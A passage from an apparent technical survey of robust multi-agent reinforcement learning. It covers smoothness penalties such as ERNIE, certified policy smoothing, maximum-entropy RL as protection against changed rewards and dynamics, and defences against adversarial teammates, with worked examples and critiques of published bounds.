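2. For each observation, it starts with a small change $\delta^0$ and improves it by $K$ steps of gradient ascent, $\delta^{k+1}=\delta^k+\eta\nabla_\delta D$, where $\eta$ is the step size. It keeps the change within the permitted radius. The search can't usefully start at exactly zero, because the divergence is at its minimum there and its gradient vanishes.
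3. It measures the divergence at the final $\delta^K$ and adds $\lambda$ times this amount to the backbone's loss.
4. It updates the policies by one step of gradient descent on the total.

Bukharin and colleagues found that this procedure already improved robustness, but that training could be quite unstable. In the ordinary version, step 4 treats $\delta^K$ as a fixed number. But the search in step 2 used the policy's own gradients, so changing the policy also changes the perturbation that the next search will find. They therefore reformulated the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and knows how a follower will respond. The policy is the leader and the perturbation the follower, and the gradient gains a second term:

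$$\frac{dR}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial R}{\partial\theta}+\frac{\partial R}{\partial\delta^K}\,\frac{d\delta^K}{d\theta}.$$

A policy with one parameter shows the difference. Let the action be $\theta o$ and let $D$ be the squared change in the action, $(\theta\delta)^2$. With $\theta=1$, one search step of size $\eta=0.5$ moves the perturbation from $\delta^0=0.1$ to $\delta^1=0.2$. The first term of the gradient is 0.08. The second term, which arises because a steeper policy moves the search further, is also 0.08. The ordinary update omits this second term, so it misses half of the gradient that flattens the policy.

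Approximating the second term takes only two additional backward passes through the network. In a navigation task with three agents, 50 episodes took 1.127 seconds with MADDPG, 1.829 with ERNIE and 3.250 with M3DDPG, which trains each agent against worst-case actions by the others. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* measured a smaller overhead in StarCraft, about 42% on both MADDPG and QMIX.

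### How much reward a smooth policy can lose

Bukharin and colleagues prove a bound on the damage. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, the policy has Lipschitz constant $L$, and an attacker changes its input by at most $\epsilon$ at every step. Then, from any starting state,

$$|V^{\pi}-V^{\tilde\pi}|\ \le\ \frac{2L\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $V^{\pi}$ is the expected return without the attack and $V^{\tilde\pi}$ the return with it. The environment itself need not be smooth.

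The proof adds up the effect of the attack over time. At each step, the attack changes the action probabilities by at most $L\epsilon$ in total, and so changes the distribution of the next state by at most $L\epsilon$. These changes accumulate, so after $t$ steps the state distribution has shifted by at most $tL\epsilon$. Since rewards are at most 1 in size, this shift reduces the return by at most $\sum_t\gamma^t tL\epsilon=\gamma L\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. The changed actions in those states reduce it by at most another $\sum_t\gamma^tL\epsilon=L\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The two sums add up to $L\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is half the published bound because Bukharin and colleagues round each sum up.

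Even the tighter version is weak at the discount factors that researchers normally use. For $\epsilon=0.1$, the published bound gives:

| Discount factor | Bound on the loss | Largest possible difference between two returns | Bound is empty once $L$ reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | $2000L$ | 200 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | $20L$ | 20 | 1 |

Halving the bound doubles the limits on $L$ to 0.2 and 2. A policy with $L=0.1$ hardly reacts to its observation. If one feature moves across its full range, from −1 to 1, the policy can shift at most 10 percentage points of probability between actions. The graded Marine policy above, with $L=10$, is far outside the useful range at either discount factor.

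Bukharin and colleagues say their results extend to teams if the joint state and joint action replace a single agent's. This is true of this theorem, but the constant is then the joint policy's. If an attacker perturbs all five Marines and each has constant $L$, the probabilities of their joint actions can change by up to $5L\epsilon$, so the guarantee weakens as the team grows. The proof also assumes that the policy depends only on the current state, so it doesn't cover agents that act on their histories.

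The theorem also doesn't certify a policy trained with ERNIE, because the penalty never measures $L$. The penalty covers only observations that occur in training, and gradient ascent may miss the worst perturbation. To guarantee a value of $L$, a designer has to control the network's weights. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) describes a standard upper bound on $L$, which is the product of the maximum factors by which each layer can stretch its input. *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (2025) uses a similar method to build single-agent policies with a chosen Lipschitz constant and derives a certificate from that constant, though its bound is loose.

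### Whether a smooth policy can also be a good one

A policy that ignores its observations has $L=0$ and is usually useless, so the defence needs policies that are both smooth and good. Bukharin and colleagues prove that such policies exist if the environment is smooth, meaning that, for any fixed action, moving from state $s$ to $s'$ changes the reward by at most $L_r\|s-s'\|$ and the distribution of the next state by at most $L_P\|s-s'\|$. The value of each action then changes by at most $L_Q\|s-s'\|$, where $L_Q=L_r+\gamma L_P/(1-\gamma)$.

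The policy they construct chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}$, where $Q^*$ is the optimal value of the action and $\beta=\ln|A|/\kappa$ for a team with $|A|$ joint actions and a chosen tolerance $\kappa$. It is smooth because $Q^*$ is. It is also nearly optimal, because it mixes actions substantially only when their values are close. Their theorem limits its loss to $2\kappa/(1-\gamma)$ and its Lipschitz constant to $|A|\ln|A|\,L_Q/\kappa$. (The published proof has a gap where it bounds the probability of bad actions. A standard result closes it: choosing actions in this way costs at most $\ln|A|/\beta=\kappa$ per step, and therefore at most $\kappa/(1-\gamma)$ overall.)

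A smaller $\kappa$ brings the policy closer to the optimum but makes it sharper. One example has $\gamma=0.9$, two actions and a very smooth environment with $L_r=L_P=0.1$, so $L_Q=1$. To keep the loss below 1, $\kappa$ has to be 0.05, and the constant $L$ can then be as high as 27.7. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the robustness theorem already gives no useful guarantee at $L=1$. No other choice of $\kappa$ helps, because the two bounds on the loss always add up to at least 47, while returns can differ by only 20. Real policies may do much better than these worst-case bounds, but the two theorems together don't show that a policy can be both nearly optimal and robust, even in this easy case.

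The smoothness assumption is also stricter than it looks, because two next-state distributions that share no outcomes are at the maximum distance of 2, however close those outcomes are. Bukharin and colleagues mention a simulated pendulum as a typical smooth environment, but the condition fails if the pendulum's next position follows exactly from its current one, since two nearly identical positions then lead to different outcomes. Some randomness in the motion would fix this by making the distributions overlap.

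Smoothness can also make it harder for a team to coordinate. Suppose two Marines score only when they shoot the same enemy. The policy in the theorem could put nearly all its probability on "both left" and "both right", but the Marines would need a shared random draw to carry it out. If they choose independently, each smooth policy has to pass through a region where it sometimes picks either target as the better one changes from left to right. At the midpoint, two Marines with identical policies choose different targets half the time. With constant $L$, the region is at least $2/L$ wide, so at $L=1$ it covers the whole range of a feature that runs from −1 to 1.

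In tasks like this, a small difference in observation should change the action, so the penalty works against the reward. Bukharin and colleagues reply that many environments are rough only in a few places. A lunar lander's reward, for example, varies gradually in flight and jumps when it lands or crashes. They also argue that a sharp optimal policy is typically fragile, so a smoother one may earn more reward once disturbances occur. This second argument is convincing when sensor errors are about as large as the differences that matter, since the agent couldn't have relied on those differences anyway. With accurate sensors, smoothing only reduces reward. Bukharin and colleagues suggest letting $\lambda$ vary with the state, but leave this to future work. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) classes ERNIE's policies as sub-optimal policies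 for smooth settings.

### Traffic lights and particles

The main experiments simulated four traffic lights on a two-by-two grid of roads. Each light had its own agent, which chose an action every second, and cars entered each incoming lane at 700 per hour. The reward fell with queues, waiting, delays, emergency stops and changes of the light, and rose with the number of cars that got through. Bukharin and colleagues then tested the trained agents with noisy observations and with car speeds, traffic flows and road networks that differed from those in training. They ran each algorithm five times.

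With COMA, an actor-critic method, as the backbone, the average rewards were:

| Condition | COMA | ERNIE | ERNIE without the Stackelberg term |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | −93.97 | −78.39 | −83.07 |
| Observation noise 0.1 | −108.05 | −86.37 | −84.66 |
| Observation noise 1.0 | −113.24 | −102.45 | −101.37 |
| Cars at 30 m/s | −108.45 | −91.73 | −91.69 |

ERNIE scores higher than COMA in every row, including the undisturbed one, so part of its advantage does not come from handling disturbances better. Relative to their own undisturbed scores, ERNIE loses 8 points under light noise and COMA loses 14, but under heavy noise ERNIE loses more, 24 points to COMA's 19. The penalty may simply have helped the agents learn the task, since earlier single-agent work used a similar penalty to learn from less data. The Stackelberg term helped in the undisturbed environment and made little difference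 elsewhere.

The results on larger road networks depend heavily on the underlying learning algorithm. Bukharin and colleagues copied the four trained agents to fill four-by-four and six-by-six grids. With QCOMBO, a method that learns scores for each agent and for the whole team, ERNIE improved the reward from −401.64 to −217.21 on the smaller grid and from −320.66 to −152.60 on the larger. Without the Stackelberg term, the reward on the larger grid improved only to −213.20. With COMA, the full method did slightly worse than the undefended agents on both grids (−394.14 against −384.17, and −337.25 against −330.55), while the version without the Stackelberg term did slightly better.

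They also trained agents to ignore random Gaussian perturbations instead of worst-case ones. Those agents coped well with Gaussian noise but badly with changed car speeds. Over ten training runs per method, ERNIE's best runs were no better than the baseline's, but its worst runs were much better. A designer who can train only one team may care more about the worst runs than the average.

The particle experiments used two-dimensional worlds in which agents cover landmarks, chase prey or communicate. As the noise in the observations increased, ERNIE matched or beat MADDPG in all four tasks. M3DDPG also gave some protection, although it was designed for hostile actions. In a variant of ERNIE for large groups, each agent responds to the average behaviour of the others, and ERNIE perturbs the distribution of the group's states. With up to 30 agents, its reward fell more slowly than the baseline's.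 Wider networks helped as well. Networks with 32 to 256 units per layer performed similarly under light disturbance, but those with 32 or 64 units fell behind sharply as it grew.

All these observation tests used noise, so they don't show how ERNIE would fare against a learned attacker.

### Extending the penalty to hostile actions

ERNIE-A, an extension, applies the same idea to what teammates do. It penalizes the team's value estimate for changing too much when up to $m$ agents change their actions:

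$$R^A(s,\mathbf a)=\max_{\mathbf a'\text{ differs from }\mathbf a\text{ in at most }m\text{ agents}}\big(Q(s,\mathbf a)-Q(s,\mathbf a')\big)^2.$$

The algorithm tries every alternative action for every agent, keeps the single change that moves $Q$ the most, and repeats this until it has made $m$ changes. For five Marines with 12 actions each, one round takes 60 evaluations. Bukharin and colleagues found $m=1$ sufficient. In the traffic task, they adversarially changed a random agent's action 3% or 5% of the time, and ERNIE-A kept a higher reward than both baselines.

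The penalty shrinks the differences in $Q$ between one agent's actions, but the agent needs those differences to choose well. If one Marine's mistake really would lose the battle, a value estimate that doesn't reflect this is wrong. So $\lambda$ has to be small enough to preserve real differences, and the defence can only reduce overreactions to a teammate's error, not the harm the error does directly.

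*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization*, which proposes an alternative regulariser called MIR3, objects that ERNIE "considers all agents as potential adversaries". On this view, ERNIE shares M3DDPG's flaw. A team that prepares for every teammate to turn hostile may become too pessimistic to cooperate, or may prepare for so many threats that it cannot resist the attacks that do occur.

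The objection fits M3DDPG better than ERNIE. ERNIE's main penalty perturbs each agent's observation separately and never models a teammate as hostile. The MIR3 paper describes ERNIE as smoothing the value function, but this is true only of ERNIE-A, not of the main method. Even ERNIE-A changed only one agent's action at a time in the experiments. Still, a smooth response to observations offers no direct protection when the observations are accurate and a teammate is actually behaving differently. The MIR3 experiments test this case by fully hijacking one agent, and *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses ERNIE as a baseline against attacks on actions.

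### Certified smoothing for teams

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee without any knowledge of $L$. The agent adds Gaussian noise to its observation many times, records which action its network picks each time, and takes the most frequent one. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the top action appears with probability $p_A$ and the runner-up with probability $p_B$, then no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

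$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can change the choice, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For $\sigma=0.1$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, this radius is 0.128. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extended the method from image classifiers to single agents that act over many steps, and suggested teams as a next step.

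Mu, Ruan and colleagues (2022) apply certified smoothing to cooperative teams in *Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They estimate the probabilities from a finite number of samples, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong, and a team needs one for every agent at every step. With four agents and a 1% error rate, the chance of at least one false certificate is up to 4% per step. Dividing the permitted error among the agents would fix this but leave many of them without a certificate. Mu and colleagues instead use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false certificates, and they make it easier for an agent to pass if its action matters little to the team. They measure importance by the difference between the value of the agent's current action and the average value of its alternatives. This difference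 is in units of reward, so doubling all rewards would change which agents pass, and it is hard to see why the strength of a statistical guarantee should depend on the scale of the rewards.

A certified action is useful only if the team still earns its reward, so Mu and colleagues also compute a lower bound on its total reward. When they cannot certify an agent's choice, they explore the games that follow from both its most frequent and second most frequent actions. The lowest total reward in the resulting tree of games is the bound. They tested this on two small grid games with QMIX and with VDN, a simpler related method that adds up the agents' scores.

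For four VDN agents in the game Switch, the guaranteed reward was 19.4 for perturbations up to a radius of 0.0147, and the team still earned 19.4 under a gradient attack of that size. More smoothing noise raised the radius to 0.036 but lowered the guaranteed reward to 14, close to the 14.4 that the team earned under attack. QMIX agents in the same game had a guaranteed reward of −20, so their behaviour was stable but poor. These radii are small compared with the StarCraft attack on a single Stalker, which changed 96 features by 8.33 in total. That corresponds to an average Euclidean length of at least 0.85, more than 20 times the largest radius, although the comparison is rough because the games differ.

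Two later papers on certification study single agents. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) trains policies to have a larger certified radius. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) reports that training agents to avoid risk generally raises their certified reward, especially for large perturbations, but that too much risk aversion can reverse the gain.

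### A smoothness penalty for robots on a grid

*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026) is the most direct recent test of smoothness training for a team. Four agents that share one PPO policy have to reach their goals on an 8×8 grid with obstacles. Each agent sees a 5×5 binary window that marks obstacles, other agents and the direction of its goal. If a false reading sends one agent into another's path, the whole team can jam.

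Ahmed's first method, Adv-PPO, uses a penalty of the same form as ERNIE's: the largest KL divergence that an observation change within a small radius can cause in the policy. It also trains on attacked observations, adds a second penalty for random perturbations, and keeps the version of the policy that performs best under attack. The second method fine-tunes that policy with MACER, a loss that rewards a larger certified radius under randomized smoothing. Success is the share of agents that reach their goals, and the worst case is the lowest score over 21 attack settings.

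| Method | Success without attack | Average under attack | Worst case | Mean certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 95.8% | 73.3% | 2.5% | 0.088 |
| Adv-PPO | 96.7% | 92.4% | 59.2% | 0.139 |
| Adv-PPO with MACER | 95.0% | 94.8% | 77.5% | 0.141 |
| Adv-PPO, then MACER as a separate last stage | 57.5% | 61.4% | 0.8% | 0.207 |

Gaining robustness barely reduced performance here, perhaps because the task rarely requires a policy to react differently to similar observations. A real obstacle changes an input by 1, while the attacks used in the penalty change it by at most 0.15, so a policy can ignore small changes and still react fully to obstacles. In StarCraft, where health and distance vary continuously, meaningful changes are harder to separate from attacks. Because the smoothness penalty was combined with other methods, its share of the gain from 2.5% to 59.2% cannot be determined.

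The last row shows why a large certified radius is a poor goal by itself. In that version, a new network learned smooth behaviour from games that the Adv-PPO policy had played. It then made its own mistakes, reached situations absent from those games, and failed even without an attack. As Ahmed acknowledges, the certificates also apply only to a policy that votes over noisy copies of its observation. Adding this vote lowers success without attack to about 65%, so Ahmed deploys the policies without it, and therefore without a guarantee. The best policy's certified radius is also small. Changing all 75 inputs by 0.2, as the attacks may do, moves the observation a Euclidean distance of 1.73, about 12 times that radius.

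Ahmed also repeated the ten-step gradient attack from five random starting points and kept the lowest success rate. At a limit of 0.2 per input, PPO scored 72.5%, Adv-PPO 79.2% and the version with MACER 82.5%. At 0.3, the scores were 42.5%, 68.3% and 75.8%. The order stays the same, but the gaps are much smaller than in the worst-case column. Undefended PPO's 72.5% is odd, because Ahmed reports that a single gradient step with a limit of 0.2 reduced it to 2.5%. More steps should normally make an attack stronger, so the ten-step attack was probably far from the worst case.

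## Why rewarding randomness can protect against changed rewards and dynamics

ERNIE's penalty limits how sharply a policy reacts to its observations. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning instead rewards a policy for being random, by maximising

$$J_{\text{MaxEnt}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_t+\alpha H\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big],$$

where the coefficient $\alpha$, also called the temperature, sets how much reward a unit of entropy is worth. Researchers have often added such a bonus to make agents explore. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove that it also prepares a single agent for certain changes in its rewards and in the dynamics of its environment.

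### One decision with an adversary

Suppose an agent makes a single choice with policy $\pi$, and let $\alpha=1$. An adversary knows $\pi$ but not which action the agent will draw. The adversary picks a probability distribution $q$ over the actions, and each action then pays $r(a)-\ln q(a)$ instead of $r(a)$. The agent's expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[r(a)-\ln q(a)\big]=\mathbb{E}_\pi[r(a)]+H(\pi)+D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,q).$$

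The last two terms together are the cross-entropy of $\pi$ and $q$. The KL divergence is smallest at $q=\pi$, so the adversary does the most harm by copying the agent's own policy:

$$\min_q\ \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[r(a)-\ln q(a)\big]=\mathbb{E}_\pi[r(a)]+H(\pi).$$

The right side is the maximum-entropy objective, and the left side is a worst case. For two actions, left paying 1 and right paying 0.9, the scores are:

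| Policy | Expected reward | Entropy | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Even split | 0.95 | $\ln 2\approx0.693$ | 1.643 |
| Left 52.5% of the time | 0.952 | 0.692 | 1.644 |

If the agent always goes left, the adversary sets $q(\text{left})=1$. Going left still gives a reward of 1, and the agent never receives the unlimited reward for going right. The policy in the last row is optimal. It follows the same exponential rule as ATSA's director, with probabilities proportional to $e^{r(a)}$, and the adversary's best reply gives both actions a reward of 1.644.

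### Which reward changes the set contains

Because $q(a)$ is at most 1, $-\ln q(a)$ is never negative, so this adversary can only raise rewards. That seems a strange kind of robustness, but subtracting the same constant from every reward doesn't change which policy is best. Subtracting $\ln 2$ puts the original rewards into the set (at an even $q$) and lowers the worst cases to 0.307 for always left and 0.95 for the even split. A changed reward $\tilde r$ is now in the set if

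$$\tfrac12\sum_a e^{\,r(a)-\tilde r(a)}\le 1.$$

The adversary can lower the reward for one action only by raising the reward for the other. To cut the reward for left from 1 to 0.5, it has to raise the reward for right from 0.9 to at least 1.95. The set therefore excludes the simplest fault, in which the reward for left falls to 0.5 and the reward for right stays at 0.9. It also excludes a fall in both rewards. The adversary can't cut the reward for any single action by more than $\ln 2$.

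Eysenbach and Levine's multi-step theorem uses a similar set, with a limit $\epsilon$ on the total change. The adversary can look at the policy first and make most of the change in states that the agent visits often. Eysenbach and Levine's earlier paper, *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019), had already linked maximum-entropy learning to problems with variable rewards.

They also report, surprisingly, that a higher temperature $\alpha$ makes the set smaller when rewards have the form $r-\alpha\ln q$. This happens because the adversary's compulsory bonus grows with $\alpha$. If we subtract $\alpha\ln 2$, as above, the set grows instead. At $\alpha=10$, cutting the reward for left by 0.5 requires raising the reward for right by only 0.53.

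### Changed dynamics

The result for dynamics needs more conditions:

- All rewards are positive.
- The distribution of the next state has finite entropy for every state and action.
- The agent trains on a different, "pessimistic" reward, $\bar r=\frac1T\ln r+H(s'\mid s,a)$, where $T$ is the number of steps and $s'$ the next state.
- The changed dynamics $\tilde p$ stay close to the original $p$, in the sense that

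$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi,p}\Big[\sum_t\ln\sum_{a',s'}\frac{p(s'\mid s_t,a')}{\tilde p(s'\mid s_t,a')}\Big]\le\epsilon.$$

Eysenbach and Levine then state that the return under the worst such dynamics is at least $T\exp\big(J_{\text{MaxEnt}}(\pi;p,\bar r)\big)$. Unlike the reward result, this is only a lower bound. Computing the entropy term in $\bar r$ requires a model of the dynamics, unless the next state is equally unpredictable after every state and action. In that case, the term is constant and the designer can drop it.

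The published bound is too high. In a one-step problem where the reward is always 1, the agent picks between two actions with equal probability, and a fair coin determines the next state, the bound is $e^{\ln2+\ln2}=4$, but the agent can only earn 1. The proof turns the budget into a penalty without subtracting $\epsilon$, so the bound needs an extra factor of $e^{-\epsilon}$. The smallest budget that admits the original dynamics in this example is $\ln4$, which makes the corrected bound exactly 1. For a given $\epsilon$, the correction doesn't change which policy has the best guarantee, but the guarantee shrinks exponentially as the set grows.

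The set also excludes any change that makes a possible transition impossible, because the ratio $p/\tilde p$ is then infinite. In one experiment, Eysenbach and Levine trained a simulated robot arm to push a puck to a goal, then put an obstacle in the way. The maximum-entropy policy had learned many routes and often got around the obstacle, while a policy from standard training almost always hit it. The theorem doesn't explain this success, because the obstacle blocks transitions that used to be possible.

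They tested peg insertion against an adversary by searching for the worst displacement of the hole for each policy. With small displacements both policies succeeded nearly every time, at 1.5 or 2 cm only the maximum-entropy policy did, and beyond that neither did. When they instead moved the puck mid-episode, only the policy with the largest entropy coefficient coped with the larger disturbances.

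But random actions don't guarantee different routes. According to *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025), rewarding policy entropy typically spreads randomness around one dominant path. Rewarding an agent for visiting varied states improved performance when obstacles appeared and didn't reduce it under smaller, more uniform disturbances.

### Choosing the disturbance first

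Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, approach the problem from the other direction. They choose a set of disturbances and derive the penalty that protects against it. Let $\mathcal R_s$ be the set of possible reward changes $\Delta$ in state $s$. The robust value of a policy then equals its ordinary value with a penalty subtracted at each step:

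$$\Omega_s(\pi)=\max_{\Delta\in\mathcal R_s}\Big(-\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Delta(a)\Big),$$

which is the largest expected loss that a change in the set can cause. Different sets give different penalties:

| What may change | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Each reward rises by $\ln(1/\pi(a))$ or more | $-H(\pi)$, the entropy bonus |
| The same, shifted by $\ln d(a)$ for a reference policy $d$ | $D_{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,d)$ |
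| Each reward rises by $(1-\pi(a))/2$ or more | $\frac12(\lVert\pi\rVert^2-1)$, negative Tsallis entropy |
| The rewards move by a Euclidean distance of up to $\alpha_r$ | $\alpha_r\lVert\pi\rVert$ |
| The rewards as above, and the transition probabilities by up to $\alpha_P$ | $\lVert\pi\rVert(\alpha_r+\gamma\alpha_P\lVert v\rVert)$ |

The fourth row covers the fault that the entropy set leaves out. With $\alpha_r=0.5$, the adversary can cut the reward for left from 1 to 0.5 without changing the reward for right. The length $\lVert\pi\rVert$ is 1 for a policy that always takes the same action and 0.707 for an even split, so the worst-case reward is $1-0.5=0.5$ for always choosing left and $0.95-0.354=0.596$ for the even split. Below $\alpha_r=0.1$, always choosing left is best. A designer concerned about this fault should therefore penalise $\lVert\pi\rVert$ instead of rewarding entropy.

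In the last row the penalty also depends on $v$, the list of the states' values, which is why Derman and colleagues call these processes "twice regularized". Their set doesn't require the altered transition probabilities to be valid probabilities, so the penalty is positive even when all states have the same nonzero value, in which case no real change in the dynamics could matter.

In practice, using the penalty is much faster than solving the worst-case problem directly. On a five-by-five grid, evaluating one policy took 54.8 seconds with the direct method and 0.02 seconds with the penalty, and both gave the same values. Finding the best policy took 118.6 seconds with the direct method and 0.03 seconds with the penalty.

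However, the theory behind that planning method requires $\alpha_P$ to be very small. With 100 states and a discount factor of 0.99, it has to be below about 0.001. It also can't exceed a second limit, which Derman and colleagues don't explain but which works out to be the smallest transition probability from the given state. This limit is zero if any next state is impossible. StarCraft fails the condition because a Marine can't cross the map in one step.

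### Two agents that have to match

These results concern one agent that draws one action, whereas the members of a team each make their own draw.

Consider two agents who each choose left or right and earn 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. They have settled on left, but each deviates with probability 0.1. They match if both follow the convention or both deviate:

$$0.9^2+0.1^2=0.82.$$

So the team loses 0.18, nearly twice what it would lose if only one agent deviated. If five Marines had to choose the same target out of two, they would all match only 59% of the time.

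In this game, an entropy coefficient of 0.364 leads to this rate of deviation. With the same coefficient, a central controller that draws one joint action for both agents would make them match 94% of the time, because it could put most of its randomness into choosing between "both left" and "both right". Once the coefficient reaches 0.5, independent agents maximise the regularised objective by each choosing left or right with equal probability, so they match only half the time.

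The equality between entropy and worst-case reward still holds for independent agents, with $q$ ranging over joint actions. But these agents can't carry out the policy that would be optimal for a single decision-maker, so they give up more reward to get the same entropy.

*Roping in Uncertainty* (McMahan, Artiglio and Xie, 2024) extends the equivalence to games with several players who act independently. It shows that a robust Nash equilibrium, in which each player responds optimally to the others under its own worst case, is an ordinary Nash equilibrium of a game with suitable penalties. The result covers the entropy bonus, but an equilibrium can be a poor outcome for a team. In the unregularised matching game, two agents who toss coins are in equilibrium because neither can gain by changing alone, yet they earn 0.5 instead of 1. The worst-case rewards may also differ between players, which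 doesn't fit a team whose reward is always shared.

### Recent work on entropy in teams

Independent randomness harms an existing convention, but it can stop a team from adopting an arbitrary one. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a three-action game. Two agents earn 2 if both choose the first action or both choose the second, and −2 if one chooses the first and the other chooses the second. If either chooses the third action, they earn 1.

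Without an entropy bonus, a team trained to the optimum always plays the first action or always the second, and earns 2. If half the teams settle on each, agents from different teams earn 0 on average. When the entropy coefficient is above a threshold somewhere between 1.0 and 1.2, every training run converges to the same policy, which chooses the first two actions with equal probability. At 1.2, this policy chooses the third action about 44% of the time and earns about 0.69. If the agents always take their most likely action after training, they choose the third and earn 1 with any partner.

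Forkel and colleagues prove that every Dec-POMDP has such a threshold, provided the policy stores separate numbers for each history and training follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. The method also improves play between separately trained partners in Hanabi. But the resulting policy can be very poor. In the two-action matching game, left and right remain equally likely above the threshold, so taking the most likely action doesn't help. Forkel and colleagues also found that in Yokai, another cooperative game, coefficients high enough to make all runs agree produced extremely poor play.

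PPO's entropy bonus rewards randomness only in the current decision, whereas the maximum-entropy objective also rewards actions that lead to states where the agent will be more random later. The two methods are identical for a single decision, but in longer tasks Eysenbach and Levine's robustness guarantee doesn't automatically apply to MAPPO. Forkel and colleagues construct a game in which the maximum-entropy objective has two incompatible optima, however high the entropy coefficient is.

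Acting greedily after training also gives up the guarantee against changed rewards. In the example with rewards of 1 and 0.9, the greedy policy always goes left. Some protection may remain, though. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) studied single agents with safety constraints and found that the most likely actions of entropy-regularised policies are robust to noise in the actions. With the bonus, the agent learns to stay away from the constraints, and it still does so when it acts greedily. Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025), in *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, report a link between entropy regularisation and robustness to noisy observations in chaotic systems, again with one agent.

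Results from teams are less encouraging. *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration* (2024) compared versions of MAPPO on a multi-rover task with safety limits. When the task required close coordination and the limit was strict, the version with policy entropy performed worst. The paper attributes this to the algorithm's safety penalties, which grew without bound when the agents failed to stay within the limit, so the result doesn't isolate the harm from mismatched actions.

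*The Price of Paranoia* (2026) varied agents' attitudes to risk instead of entropy in the Stag Hunt. In this game, two players do best by hunting a stag together, but either can safely hunt a hare alone. With random noise in the partner's strategy, a risk-seeking version of the paper's method hunted stag more than 92% of the time, ordinary PPO about 75%, and a risk-averse version about 10%. An agent that prepares for a bad partner has good reason to hunt hare, but if both do, they lose the reward for cooperating even when neither would have let the other down.

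## A teammate that acts against the team

An adversary that controls a teammate can choose each of that teammate's actions to lower the team's reward, which is much worse than a noisy partner's random errors. The other agents still have accurate observations, but these don't indicate which teammate the adversary controls.

If each of $N$ agents is either loyal or compromised, $2^N-1$ of the $2^N$ possible combinations contain at least one compromised agent. That gives 31 cases for five Marines, 1,023 for ten agents, and more than a million for twenty. Each case has its own worst attack and may need a different response. For example, the other Marines should stop relying on Marine 1 if it is compromised, but they need it more than before if Marine 2 is compromised. Training for three million steps on each case would take 93 million steps for five agents and about three billion for ten. The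 attackers would also have to learn new attacks whenever the team improved.

MIR3 avoids this by training without attackers and penalising the mutual information between an agent's history and its actions. The methods below keep the attackers but are designed to train against fewer cases.

### Small deviations by every other agent

M3DDPG replaces the list of cases with a single assumption, that all the other agents turn hostile at once but only slightly. Li, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, built it on MADDPG, whose critic $Q_i$ already takes every agent's action as an input. In principle, agent $i$ should maximise its return while the others choose the actions that are worst for it. Finding those actions exactly at every update would be too slow, so M3DDPG moves each of the others' actions one gradient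 step in the harmful direction:

$$\hat a_j=a_j-\alpha\frac{g_j}{\|g_j\|},\qquad g_j=\nabla_{a_j}Q_i(s,a_1,\dots,a_N).$$

The critic and the actor then learn as if the others had taken the actions $\hat a_j$. With $\alpha=0$ the method is ordinary MADDPG, and if $\alpha$ is too large the agents may fail to learn good policies. Li and colleagues tried $\alpha$ values of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001.

Steps this small don't prepare an agent for a teammate that works against it. Suppose two robots push a crate with forces $a_1$ and $a_2$ and score $-(a_1+a_2-2)^2$, so they do best when each pushes with force 1. A deviation of 0.1 by the second robot lowers the score by 0.01, and the first robot's best policy is still to push with force 1. If an adversary makes the second robot push backwards with force 1, the score falls to −4. The first robot could restore it to 0 by pushing with force 3, but it would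 not have learned to do this in training. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their agents meet only locally worst situations and may behave badly against drastically different strategies.

They also designed M3DDPG mainly for opponents. Their four test tasks, which included keeping a rival away from a landmark and chasing prey, all mixed cooperation with competition. When they trained a new opponent to minimise the trained agents' reward, M3DDPG earned more reward than MADDPG in all four tasks. They reasoned that only competitors should need perturbing, but found that smaller perturbations to collaborators also helped. None of these tests included a teammate that acted against its own team.

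### Checking every set of attackers

RoM-Q allows attackers to take any action but fixes their number at $K$. Nisioti, Bloembergen and Kaisers (2021), in *Robust Multi-agent Q-learning in Cooperative Games with Adversaries*, compute the value of a state by going through every set $C$ of $K$ agents:

$$V(s)=\min_{|C|=K}\ \max_{\pi_{-C}}\ \min_{a_C}\ \sum_{a_{-C}}\pi_{-C}(a_{-C}\mid s)\,Q(s,a_C,a_{-C}).$$

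For each set of attackers, the algorithm finds the remaining agents' best policy against the attackers' worst actions, then keeps the set with the lowest value. It needs no simulated attacks because it calculates their effects from its own table of action values.

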